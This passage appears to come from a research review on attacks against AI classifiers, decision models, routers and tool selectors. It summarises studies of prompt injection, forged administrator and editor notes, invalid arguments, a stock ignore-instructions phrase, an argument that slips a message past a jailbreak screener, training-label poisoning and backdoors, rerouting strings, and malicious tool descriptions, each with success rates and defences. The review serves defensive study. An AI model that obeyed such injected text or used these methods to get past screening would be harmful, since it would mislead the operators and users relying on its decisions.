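Estimates of how many of these flips are real errors differ. Xu and colleagues showed 250 successful examples to three independent annotators. A majority judged 91.6% of them to be natural, to leave the correct answer unchanged and to contain no decisive evidence for another answer. Wang and colleagues ran the published JevOut code on their own three benchmarks, where it flipped 125 of 221 decisions. Their checker found new facts in 99 of the 125 and passed only 24. Counting only those 24 lowers the success rate from 56.6% to 10.9%.

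Both findings can be true because they come from different tests. JevOut allows new facts that don't make another answer correct, and its annotators looked for decisive evidence. Wang and colleagues reject any new fact, including irrelevant ones that shouldn't have changed the answer. So 10.9% is a low estimate of how often the attack caused an error on those benchmarks, and 56.6% is a high one.

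For the bank, an attack that gets an account closed is equally successful whether the attacker invented a detail or argued well. The difference matters for defence because code may be able to check an invented payment against the ledger, but checking the ledger can't refute an argument that the customer's complaint "really" amounts to a request to close the account.

### Twelve attacks on the same model

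Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested commands and arguments on the same questions in *JevAdvBench*, so their study is the most useful for comparing the two. They wrote or adapted 862 questions in 71 scenarios, such as sorting support tickets, moderating posts and checking an agent's tool calls. They then applied twelve kinds of attack to Jev. A language model proposed most of the edits to the questions and revised them based on Jev's answers. The same model then did most of the reviewing, discarding edits that seemed to change the correct answer, and a second model confirmed the removals. This left 5,586 of the original 7,802 edited questions.

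Overall, the attacks flipped 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. Repeating unchanged requests gave a wrong answer 0.17% of the time, so random variation explains almost none of this. The main results were:

| What the attacker adds or changes | Correct decisions flipped |
|---|---|
| A command to disregard the task and return a chosen answer | 92.0% |
| A notice that poses as an administrator's | 86.1% |
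| A plausible but invalid argument | 77.2% |
| Background that doesn't bear on the question | 67.4% |
| A third party's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
| Small changes to the spelling of words | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% |
| A paraphrased sentence | 8.0% |
| A new order for the options | 2.4% |

The 46.3% is an average over attacks of very different strength, so it isn't the chance that a determined attacker succeeds. For 91.5% of the questions Jev had answered correctly, at least one of the twelve attacks worked.

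Rewording has little effect on Jev, but adding content that points towards an answer has a large effect. Invalid arguments were nearly as effective as outright commands, and their success doesn't seem to depend on commands within them. When Hu and colleagues excluded the 17 arguments that contained command-like keywords, the rest still had a flip rate of 77.6%.

They also sent the same edited questions to eight open models, and flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of those models' correct decisions. Arguments, opinions and background worked better than planted commands on seven of the eight. Two models that choose an answer by how similar it is to the text were less affected by commands, but most of the time they chose wrong options that differed from a right one by a single detail. Training with reinforcement learning, which TypeSafe AI uses for Jev, doesn't appear to cause or fix the vulnerability,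 since a small open model had the same flip rate before and after it.

Language models did most of the checking in this benchmark, and 586 of the 862 reference answers are the ones Jev gave consistently over ten runs. A panel of three language-model agents agreed with nearly all of Jev's answers, but a mistake that models share could pass both steps. The 67.4% for the background attack is the least reliable figure in the table because it depends most on the review. The review removed 57% of that attack's edits, since much of the supposedly irrelevant text turned out to be relevant to the question.

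Hu and colleagues also tried an argument on Agentgateway, a working open-source program that sits between users and a language model and can use Jev to screen messages. The gateway blocks any message that Jev scores at 2 or more out of 3 as an attempt to make the model drop its rules. A well-known message of this kind scored 2.5. After the attacker inserted an argument that the request was harmless, the score fell below 1.9 in all three trials, and the gateway let the message through. The attacker had developed that argument against a different question and had never practised on the gateway.

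*Jev as a judge* (Frichette and Al-Kassar, 2026), from the security company Datadog, reports a related weakness: a fake classification policy in the input can steer Jev's decisions and get past a check on risky tool calls in LangChain, a toolkit for building agents. Like the fake administrator's notice, the fake policy claims authority it doesn't have, so it falls somewhere between an order and an argument.

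### Why the rates run from 1.8% to 92%

All of these rates come from one version of one model and cover only decisions that Jev got right before the attack.

| Study | What the attacker writes | Wrong answers that count | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | A request for an unrelated action | One, set by the test case | 1.8%, or 3.5% after a search |
| Wang and colleagues | Labelled comments with no new facts | Any | 34.7% |
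| Xu and colleagues | Unlabelled background | One, the likeliest | 61.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | An invalid argument | Any | 77.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | A command to give a certain answer | Any | 92.0% |

Differences in scoring explain little of the gap between 1.8% and 34.7%. Wu and Lim's attacker needed one particular wrong answer, while Wang and colleagues' attacker succeeded with any, but counting every change of answer in Wu and Lim's first experiment only raises the rate to 3.3%. Xu and colleagues also required a particular wrong answer, and got it most of the time. The choice of target matters more. Xu and colleagues picked the wrong option that was already closest to being chosen, while Wu and Lim's targets came from a fixed list and were mostly far from being chosen.

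Unlike an instruction, an argument gives the model a reason, good or bad, to judge the case differently. Training a model to ignore commands in its data doesn't prepare it for arguments, because the model's task is to weigh what the text says. For example, a bank that asks whether a complaint is urgent wants the model to consider the content of the complaint.

Wang and colleagues go further and write that injected instructions rarely work on typed decision models, citing Wu and Lim. The 92.0% in JevAdvBench makes that hard to accept as a general rule. (Wang and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier version of JevAdvBench, which used fixed templates and no search.) A likely explanation is that Wu and Lim's injections are requests for some other action, such as a transfer, while Jev is answering a question about what to do next for the user. The commands in JevAdvBench name an answer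 to that question. No study here varied this feature alone, so the explanation remains a guess.

The attacker's effort also explains a good part of the gap. On a sample of JevAdvBench cases, the first attempt flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. In the JevOut tests, a single sentence written with the target in mind redirected 16.9% of Jev's decisions, while repeated attempts redirected 61.4%. Wang and colleagues flipped 17.1% with a fixed one-line opinion and no search. An attacker with one attempt and no feedback might therefore flip about 13% to 17% of decisions on these benchmarks, which is still several times Wu and Lim's rate. Wu and Lim's search added little, perhaps because it only reworded the same request.

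The rest probably comes from the tasks. Wu and Lim's cases are clear because the user wanted one thing, the attacker's tool does another, and very little in the text makes that tool look like a sensible next step. The MuSR stories require an overall judgment on conflicting evidence, and the comments worked about three times as often there as on the yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues also wrote 18 small records in which a mechanical rule determines every answer, and Jev followed only 11.9% of the unauthorised additions to them. Those additions were not found through a search, so part of the drop may reflect less effort by the attacker.

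Clear tasks and tool selection aren't the same thing, though. Tool routing was Jev's worst category in the JevOut tests and close to its best in Wu and Lim's. In the JevOut tests, the attacker wrote into the user's own request and tried to make Jev choose the runner-up tool. In Wu and Lim's, the attacker wrote into a tool's output and usually tried to make Jev choose a tool unrelated to the task.

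The bank's model can therefore be hard to manipulate on one question and easy on another. When a customer asks only for a balance and a payment reference contains a demand to close the account, the situation resembles Wu and Lim's cases. A long dispute in which the model must decide whether a claim deserves a refund looks much more like a MuSR story, and the person who wants the money may have written most of the text.

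The high rates also depend on the attacker being able to practise. In these studies, the attacker knew the question and the correct answer and saw the probabilities after each attempt, whereas someone sending an invoice to a bank would usually see none of this. Practising on another model is a partial substitute. Xu and colleagues tested both successful and unsuccessful texts on models they had not developed them for. When the new model shared no weights with the original, between 21.1% and 31.2% of decisions still moved to the chosen wrong option. The attacker would still have to guess the bank's question and options.

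## Experiments on text classifiers and on language models asked for a label

Text classifiers such as spam filters, review sorters and comment moderation systems are much older than typed decision models. They have always returned only a label from a short list, and people have still fooled them.

### From small edits to whole rewrites

Most early attacks, from before large language models, were small edits, such as changing a few letters or swapping a word for a synonym. A human reader still sees the same complaint or insult, but the classifier assigns a different label. *RTD-Guard* (2026) and *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), both papers on defences, cite the landmark attacks. HotFlip used the classifier's own internals to choose which characters to change. TextBugger targeted real-world applications. BERT-ATTACK (2020) used BERT, an early language model, to pick replacement words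 that fooled classifiers built on BERT itself.

Edits like these seem to matter less for current models. In the JevAdvBench tests, misspellings and synonyms changed far fewer of Jev's decisions than invalid arguments did.

Attackers can now have a language model rewrite the whole message. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) tested this on language models that label spam and hate speech. In black-box tests, where the attacker can't see inside the target model, the rewrites changed the label in 48% and 53% of cases on two spam datasets and in 93% on hate speech. Many rewrites worked on the first attempt, before any refinement. A changed label is an error only if the rewritten message is still spam or hateful, because a message with the offending part removed should pass.

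### Planted notes on a news classifier

Adding text to an article is simpler than rewriting it. In *Ranked but Not Stopped*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often added text moves a classifier to a label the attacker chose. They used AG News, a standard collection of news articles in four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). For each of 200 articles, they assigned one wrong topic as the attacker's target and inserted text naming that topic. They tested five kinds of text, such as a command to override the task, a fake system note or a hashtag. Each went before the article, after it or in a separate notes field, which made fifteen attacked versions per article.

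Of the five systems, gpt-6-luna is a commercial model that answers through OpenAI's Decisions API, and open-bosun is a small open typed decision model. Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash are general language models that were told to reply with the letter of one option. The NLI encoder is an older kind of classifier that scores how well each possible label follows from the text.

| System | Correct without an attack | Hijack rate, all 15 versions | Hijack rate, plain note | Hijack rate, note claiming certainty |
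|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 88% | 15% | 27% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 18% | 21% | 100% |
| gpt-6-luna | 84% | 24% | 60% | 99% |
| NLI encoder | 90% | 30% | 49% | 63% |
| open-bosun | 78% | 54% | 86% | 91% |

The hijack rates exclude articles that the system had put under the attacker's topic before the attack. The last two columns come from a second set of 200 articles, in which the note always came at the end.

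The dispute over whether a changed answer is a wrong one hardly applies here, because a note about a sports article doesn't change the article's topic, and the attacker always targeted a wrong topic.

The averages in the third column make the better systems look safer than they are. Kimi-K3 has the lowest rate, at 15%, but in a repeat of the test, at least one of the fifteen versions succeeded for 158 of its 191 eligible articles (83%). The second figure matters more if an attacker can send the same article several times with different additions.

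#### Notes work better than commands

The plain note is written to look like a record that editors have already checked the article's topic. It hijacked between 21% and 60% of the eligible articles on the three systems that Yao and colleagues reached through a provider's API (gpt-6-luna, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash). When the note also called the label certain and asked for full probability, the rate rose to between 99% and 100%. With the claim of certainty but no request about probability, the rate was between 79% and 90%.

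Nobody needed to query the models to write that note. Yao and colleagues also let an attacker search through combinations of handwritten parts, guided by each model's probabilities, and the resulting texts hijacked 89% to 100% of eligible articles on all five systems. For Qwen3.8-Flash the search found nothing better than the handwritten note it started with. (The paper is mainly about whether a model's own confidence gives a hijack away, and a gate on that confidence missed most of them.)

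Commands were less effective than the plain note. A text that told the model to disregard its instructions and answer with complete certainty hijacked 2% of eligible calls on gpt-6-luna, 4% on Kimi-K3 and 14% on Qwen3.8-Flash. In the same run, which covered all three positions, the plain note hijacked 50%, 21% and 16%.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found the same pattern in a security setting. It tested gpt-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, on labeling log entries as malicious or benign when an attacker had written text into the logs. The stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions had little effect, probably because developers train models against it. But forged claims of authority, such as a fake message from the security team's leader, suppressed the "malicious" label on 68% of the 120 malicious samples.

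That study also tested restricting the model's output as a defence, which is an unusually direct test of the classifier-only idea. The restriction didn't prevent the attack. It acts on what the model returns, and by then the forged claim has already changed how the model weighs the evidence.

These results are hard to reconcile with JevAdvBench, where commands worked even better against Jev than invalid arguments did. Part of the difference may be that the JevAdvBench attacker revised each command in response to Jev's answers, while Yao and colleagues sent one fixed text. The models also differ, and some may have been trained more to resist commands than others. In any case, a model's resistance to familiar commands is poor evidence that it would resist a forged note.

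Yao and colleagues never told the model in their prompts to disregard instructions inside the article. Many developers would include such a warning, so the rates may be too high for a carefully built system, though by how much is unclear. The warning would probably work best against the command, which was already the weak attack on the API-served systems. The plain note contains only a false statement about the article, so a model could follow the warning and still be misled by the note.

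#### Easier and harder tasks

Yao and colleagues repeated the attack on two other tasks, each with 200 entries and nine attacked versions of every entry. The easier task was to say whether an encyclopedia entry describes a company, an athlete, an animal or a film. Without an attack, the systems got 96.5% to 100% of these right. The harder task was to sort Yahoo Answers questions into four easily confused categories, such as education and family. The systems got only 71% to 77.5% of those right without an attack.

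The difference was large for two systems. Out of 1,800 attacked versions, attacks hijacked Kimi-K3 36 times on the easy task and 337 times on the harder one, and hijacked Qwen3.8-Flash 52 times on the easy task and 521 times on the harder one. This agrees with the results on Jev, where attacks worked best on questions that called for an overall judgment.

The other three systems fit less well. Open-bosun's count rose from 542 to 702, and the NLI encoder's fell slightly, from 456 to 439. The most striking case is gpt-6-luna, which was hijacked 739 times on the easy task and 801 times on the harder one. It classified 99.5% of the encyclopedia entries correctly without an attack, but at least one of the nine versions hijacked it on 196 of the 200 entries. The attack texts also differed between the two tasks, so difficulty may not account for all of the change even in Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

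High accuracy on ordinary messages is therefore weak evidence of accuracy under attack. The bank's assistant might never confuse "balance" with "account closure" in a year of messages from honest users, yet do so reliably when an attacker puts a suitably worded note in a payment reference.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test of whether larger models are harder to manipulate. They turned language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and fine-tuning (further training) on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The models came from two families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The six classification tasks included spotting spam, judging film reviews and checking whether two passwords match.

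The attacks appended a short string of tokens to the text. The strongest used the model's internals to find a separate string for each example. Attack success is the share of correctly classified examples that the model misclassified after the string was added.

Larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Accuracy without an attack was a poor guide to these differences, since the smallest Pythia model got 98% of the spam task right and the largest got 99%.

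Other kinds of attack give an equally mixed picture:

- *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested persuasive wording on 14 language models that grade answers, using seven kinds of persuasion on six benchmarks. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave way more often than the one with 8 billion, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o mini. These models returned scores rather than labels.
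- Li and Shan (2025), in *Semantics as a Shield*, a study mainly about renaming the labels, reanalysed old results on 200 film reviews that each carried one fixed line asking for the wrong label. Accuracy under this attack ran from 49% to 89% across nine model configurations, with no clear trend by size. A configuration recorded as "GPT-5" came last and one recorded as "GPT-4o-mini" came first. Li and Shan could not verify which models had really run, though, and had no matching accuracy on the same reviews without the line, so the ranking deserves little weight.
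- Among the three sizes of Kev, the smallest gave way most often to Wang and colleagues' comments, but the other two were almost level.

#### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training improved robustness far more than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool under their correct labels, and retrained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary text usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power in total.

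Training against the strongest attack also protected models against a weaker one, but the protection depended on where the attacker put the string. When the string moved from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it went at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. The models had apparently learned only to discount odd text near the end, rather than to ignore irrelevant text wherever it appears.

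The attacker can also simply try harder. Howe and colleagues worked out how much computing power an attacker needs to keep succeeding 2% of the time as the defender trains for longer. On the spam task the relation is roughly

attack compute ∝ (defence compute)^*s*, with *s* < 1

so the attacker's bill grows more slowly than the defender's. If *s* were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. With larger models the whole curve shifts in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually become the cheaper side. This is an extrapolation from models with at most about 12 billion parameters.

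The strings in these experiments contain no arguments, claims of authority or evidence, so training a model to discount them may give it no protection against a forged editor's note.

### Corrupting the training labels

All the attacks so far change the text that a trained model reads. In label-flipping poisoning, the attacker acts before the model is trained, changing the labels on the training examples but not their text, so that the model learns to misclassify ordinary messages. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a case in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate made a spam filter much worse at catching spam.

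This attack needs a different kind of access, because the attacker must control some of the training labels, as a malicious annotator would. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, call it a "white-box" attack for that reason, but the attacker may not need to see the model. In the threat model of *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), a third party with no access to the model contributes a few mislabelled examples, 3% of the total. A contractor who labels a bank's old messages could do this, but a stranger who emails the bank an invoice could not.

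#### General damage

An attacker who wants to make a classifier worse overall must corrupt many labels. Two studies measured this on models that sort reviews into positive and negative. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, flipped the labels with the most influence on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tested three other models with labels flipped as noise rather than chosen by an attacker.

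| Model | Which labels flipped | Accuracy, none flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Most influential | 91.1% | not tested | 83.6% | 77.2% |
| GPT-2 | Unselected | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | Unselected | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Unselected | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

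With 10% of its labels flipped, RoBERTa still scored 90.3%. Accuracy falls slowly at first and then quickly, which simple arithmetic may explain. If a share ρ of the labels is wrong at random, the right label leads the wrong one among many similar reviews by (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ. At 20% the lead is still a clear 0.6, but at 40% it is only 0.2, and at 50% the labels carry no information about the right answer. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do more local damage by concentrating the flips where they have the most effect. We can't tell from the table how much more, because the models and reviews differ. Llama's improvement at 30% also suggests that individual results can be off by several points.

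Bal and colleagues' defence, FLORAL, trains a classifier while a simulated attacker keeps flipping the labels that matter most to the classifier's decisions. With 40% of the labels already corrupted, FLORAL reached 86.4%, against RoBERTa's 77.2%. Most of that gain comes from replacing RoBERTa's final layer with a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. An ordinary support vector machine on the same features, trained without the simulated attacker, reached 85.8%.

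#### Damage to one label

An attacker who wants to cause a particular mistake needs to change far fewer labels. The clearest numbers come from sound recordings rather than text. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tested a classifier that identified vehicles by their noise. The attacker relabelled 48 training examples, 0.5% of the total, from truck to car, and the trained model then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars. Its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

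The damage stays hidden because trucks were rare. If a label accounts for a share β of the examples, getting every one of them wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β:

ΔAcc ≤ β

Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so misclassifying nearly all of them could lower accuracy by at most 2.9 points, and measured accuracy didn't fall even that much. The same limit applies to text, because it depends only on the class's share of the data. If 1% of the bank's messages are requests to close an account, a poisoned model could misclassify all of them and lose only one point of accuracy. The bank would notice only if it checked each intent separately.

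Poisoning can also install a backdoor, which leaves the model accurate until a particular trigger appears in the input. In the 3% threat model above, the attacker adds a trigger phrase to each poisoned example and changes its label. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) instead kept every label correct and used a writing style as the trigger. On film reviews, the backdoor worked almost every time once the attacker had poisoned 1% to 2% of the training data, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed around 90%. On hate speech, it worked only about 60% of the time even when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

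A large training set may not weaken such an attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 on different amounts of clean and poisoned data, and found that the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Those models generated text, so the result may not carry over exactly to classifiers. If it does, a bank that doubles its training data by adding clean examples gets much less protection against a backdoor than against random mislabelling.

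#### Wrong examples in the prompt

Many developers put a few correctly labeled messages in the prompt instead of training a model, and the model infers the task from them. Anyone who can change those examples, or the collection the application draws them from, can mislabel them.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured how wrongly labelled examples in a prompt affect a model's accuracy. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged 92.5% of short film reviews correctly when given eight correctly labelled examples, but only 47.4% when all eight labels were reversed. On AG News, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 43.9%. Reversing a single label lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on the sentiment tasks, so the harm grows with the number of wrong labels. On one task, spotting duplicate questions, accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 71.6% with every label reversed.

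The reversed examples made the model unreliable, but they didn't consistently make it give the labels they taught. On AG News, only 20.8% of its answers were the wrong topic taught by the reversed examples, so an attacker who wanted one specific label would usually fail to get it. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn reversed meanings from a handful of examples, because words like "positive" already have too strong a meaning from earlier training.

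More examples may overcome this. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model learned reversed labels for financial news, though it needed far more examples than it did to adopt a persona. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that every model tested could learn reversed labels from the prompt. Fine-tuning teaches a reversal more dependably. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reversed "yes" and "no" in a task about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point. Examples in the prompt mostly failed to teach the reversed rule, while models fine-tuned on it did much better.

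## Experiments on routers and tool selectors

A router's label takes effect at once, because it decides which model, tool or team handles a request. The best-studied kind is the model router, which companies use to save money. An expensive language model answers hard questions better than a cheap one, but the two often do equally well on easy questions, so the application sends only the hard ones to the expensive model. (A model router isn't the same thing as a service that relays API traffic, which passes each request to whichever model the developer has named.)

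### How a model router decides

The router gives each query *x* a score *S*(*x*), which estimates how much the query needs the expensive model, and compares the score with a threshold τ:

- if *S*(*x*) < τ, the cheap model answers
- if *S*(*x*) ≥ τ, the expensive model answers

The operator sets the threshold τ by scoring a sample of ordinary queries and choosing the value that sends the desired share, say half, to the expensive model. The sample has to resemble real traffic. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) found that a threshold set on general chat questions sent about 98% of maths and multiple-choice questions to the expensive model, with no attacker involved.

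The four routers studied come from RouteLLM, an open-source collection. The first looks up how the two models did on similar past questions, and the second compares learned numerical profiles of the query and the models. The third is a classifier built on BERT, and the fourth is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to rate difficulty from 1 to 5.

Some systems instead use a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and an expensive one takes over only if the cheap model's confidence is low. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Forced Deferral*, point out that the cheap model's confidence therefore determines spending. Their attack alters an image to lower that confidence, which sends the query to the expensive model. A bank that passes messages to its staff when its model's confidence is low has a similar weakness, since anyone who can lower that confidence can fill the staff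 queue.

### Sending easy questions to the expensive model

Shafran and colleagues treat routing as a security problem in its own right. They call the part of a system that decides which models run its "control plane", a term from networking, and say that it has integrity if hostile queries can't subvert its decisions. To make this precise, the operator states a policy, such as a limit ε on the share of *q* queries that may go to the expensive model:

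(queries sent to the expensive model) / *q* ≤ ε

The attacker succeeds by breaking the routing policy, even if every answer is correct. They may want to run up a company's bill or get better answers than they paid for. If an application charges 2 cents a question and the expensive model costs 5 cents, the application loses 3 cents on each question the user reroutes to that model. This gives users a clear reason to attack, whereas they often have little to gain from manipulating their own assistants.

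The attack puts a short string of meaningless tokens in front of the query. Shafran and colleagues made ten strings for each router, with full knowledge of how it scores queries, and reused each string on every query. The test queries were 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 school maths problems. Of the queries that would have gone to the cheap model, between 73% and 100% went to the expensive one instead, depending on the router and the type of question. The rate was 100% for the BERT router on all three types of question.

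Telling the router to treat a query as complex didn't work well, probably because most of these routers aren't built to follow instructions.

Knowledge of the target router helps the attacker but isn't essential. Strings made for one open-source router and tried on another moved between 16% and 82% of the eligible multiple-choice questions. Shafran and colleagues also tried all 40 strings on commercial routers whose workings they couldn't see, using the open-ended questions:

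| Service | Already sent to the expensive model | Share of the rest that moved | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79% to 91% | About 1.7 times as high |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15% to 21% | Not measured |
| OpenRouter | 4% | All with 9 strings, none with the other 31 | More than 8 times as high with those 9 |

The test covered only OpenRouter's automatic model selection, not requests for which developers choose the model themselves. NotDiamond resisted best, but it also saved the least money because it already sent most queries to the expensive model. These results date from late 2024, and the services may have changed since.

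The difference in the bills comes from how many queries each router already sent to the expensive model. Suppose a share *s* of queries goes to the expensive model at a price *c*ₑ, and the rest go to the cheap model at a price *c*꜀. The average cost is *s*·*c*ₑ + (1 − *s*)·*c*꜀, and rerouting can raise it at most to *c*ₑ, which cancels everything the router saved. If half the queries already go to the expensive model, rerouting can at most double the bill. OpenRouter sent only 4% there, so its bill could rise much further.

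#### Answer quality and filtering

The added string hardly affected the quality of answers to the open-ended questions, where average marks out of 10 changed by no more than about 0.1. On the maths problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the expensive model was much better at maths. The models behind the router could ignore the string, although the router couldn't. A model occasionally remarked on the jumble of characters but still answered the question.

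Shafran and colleagues tried to detect the meaningless strings with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. For one router, the filter caught 97% of attacked maths queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. They then made new strings with ordinary perplexity and checked one of them. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the queries containing that string.

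Evading the filter lowered the attacker's success rate. Against the BERT router on multiple-choice questions, for example, it fell from 100% to 66%. But it stayed at 70% or higher in nine of the twelve combinations of router and question type.

A second language model could inspect or paraphrase every query, but if that check costs as much as the expensive model, routing no longer saves money. Shafran and colleagues also suggest watching for users whose queries go to the expensive model unusually often. That seems more promising, because ordinary code can cap each user's spending even if the router performs badly. An attacker who can freely open new accounts can still get around the cap.

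### Sending hard questions to the cheap model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured rerouting in both directions between an expensive model, GPT-4o, and a cheap one, Mixtral 8x7B. It used the same four routers, with thresholds set so that half the queries went to each model. The attacker knows the router's internals in the first attack, only its scores in the second, and nothing about it in the third. The table gives the share of eligible maths problems that the second and third attacks rerouted.

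| Router | To the expensive model, scores known | To the expensive model, nothing known | To the cheap model, scores known | To the cheap model, nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 38.8% |
| Learned profiles | 99.2% | 62.8% | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| Similar past questions | 89.6% | 79.4% | 71.4% | 17.8% |
| Llama rating | 85.8% | 41.0% | 10.4% | 29.8% |

The attack that uses the router's internals applied directly only to the Llama router, where it moved 69.2% of the problems to the expensive model and 8.6% to the cheap one.

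Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average success rate exceeds 80%, but that can be true only of attacks that send queries to the expensive model. On these maths problems, the nine combinations of router and attack average about 80% success when sending queries to that model and 47% when sending them away from it.

The gap probably exists because adding text to a query tends to make it look more complicated. Zhang and colleagues found that, inside the Llama router, simple queries with an added string resembled complex ones. Some attempts to send queries to the cheap model backfired. On multiple-choice questions, one attack on the Llama router that was meant to raise the cheap model's share above 50% lowered it to 32.5%.

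Routing is also easier to manipulate when queries have little margin, meaning their estimates lie close to the threshold. On the router that looks up similar questions, the attack with access to the scores moved 89.6% of eligible problems across the threshold, yet it raised the router's estimates by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The estimates must lie so close together that a tiny shift carries most queries over the threshold. An operator who sets the threshold in the middle of the traffic, as both studies did, leaves many queries with little margin.

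Misrouting a hard question makes the answer worse. On the router that uses learned profiles, the share of correct maths answers fell from 38% to 15%. But users have no reason to downgrade their own questions, so Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who intercepts and edits other people's queries. Such an attacker could do more damage by changing the question itself. An attack might more plausibly arrive in a document that a customer pastes into a query, but neither study tested that. The cheap model may also be less well protected. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that routers sent most of a set of harmful requests to the weaker model, which was much worse at refusing them.

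### A detector and its adaptive test

Zhang and colleagues' defence, also called RerouteGuard, screens queries before they reach the router. A small language model compares each new query with four ordinary ones and judges whether the two queries in each pair belong to the same category, normal or attacked. If most comparisons suggest an attack, the system blocks the query. The check takes about 9 milliseconds, so it avoids the cost that rules out using a large model.

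In tests with equal numbers of normal and attacked queries, the detector's accuracy was between 99% and 100% for all three attacks. Zhang and colleagues report an average false-positive rate below 2.5% in one place and below 4% in another. On a separate set of 11,421 genuinely difficult questions, the detector wrongly blocked about 4%. Those questions most need the expensive model, so the errors affect the users the router is supposed to help.

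The alternatives did much worse. A perplexity filter missed every attack written in readable language. Prompt Guard, a general detector of malicious prompts, caught most attacks but also flagged nearly all normal queries. A majority vote of the four routers had almost no effect because the same strings fooled several of them.

The near-perfect detection rate was measured on new strings made by the same three methods that produced the detector's training examples. Zhang and colleagues also ran two adaptive attacks, which are a better test. No rerouting attempts succeeded when the attacker could see the detector's scores. When the attacker also had full access to the internals, 26% to 32% succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector.

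The detector faced adaptive attacks and held up better than the perplexity filter. But the 0% is less reliable than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues designed the attack themselves and tried only one balance between fooling the router and fooling the detector. They didn't adapt the third attack, which writes readable text, because it uses no feedback. An attacker with a new way of writing readable text might do better than either figure suggests.

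### When the attacker writes one of the options

In all the experiments so far, the attacker wrote text that the model had to classify, and the developer wrote the options. Agents that choose among outside tools often lack the protection of developer-written options, because each tool's provider writes the name and description that the model reads.

Some agents choose from thousands of tools, too many to show the model at once. A search program called a retriever first finds the few tool descriptions that best match the request, and the model picks one. This selection step can look exactly like a classifier-only design. For the tests in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) prompted the model to output only the name of one tool from the list.

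Shi and colleagues' attack, ToolHijacker, adds one malicious tool to the library. The attacker can't see the other tools, the users' requests, the retriever or the model, and so has to develop the malicious tool's description on a stand-in system. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on two libraries, one with 199 legitimate tools and the other with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and wrote 100 versions of the request for each task.

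The eight models chose a suitable tool 87% to 100% of the time without the attack, and the attacker's tool 70% to 100% of the time with it. The version of the attack that worked best against GPT-4o made it choose the attacker's tool in 96% of cases with the small library and 85% with the large one. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

Descriptions that only ordered the model to pick the tool did much worse. On GPT-4o, five handwritten attacks of this kind succeeded between 0.4% and 32% of the time. One reason is that a bare command doesn't resemble any user's request, so the retriever rarely passes it to the model.

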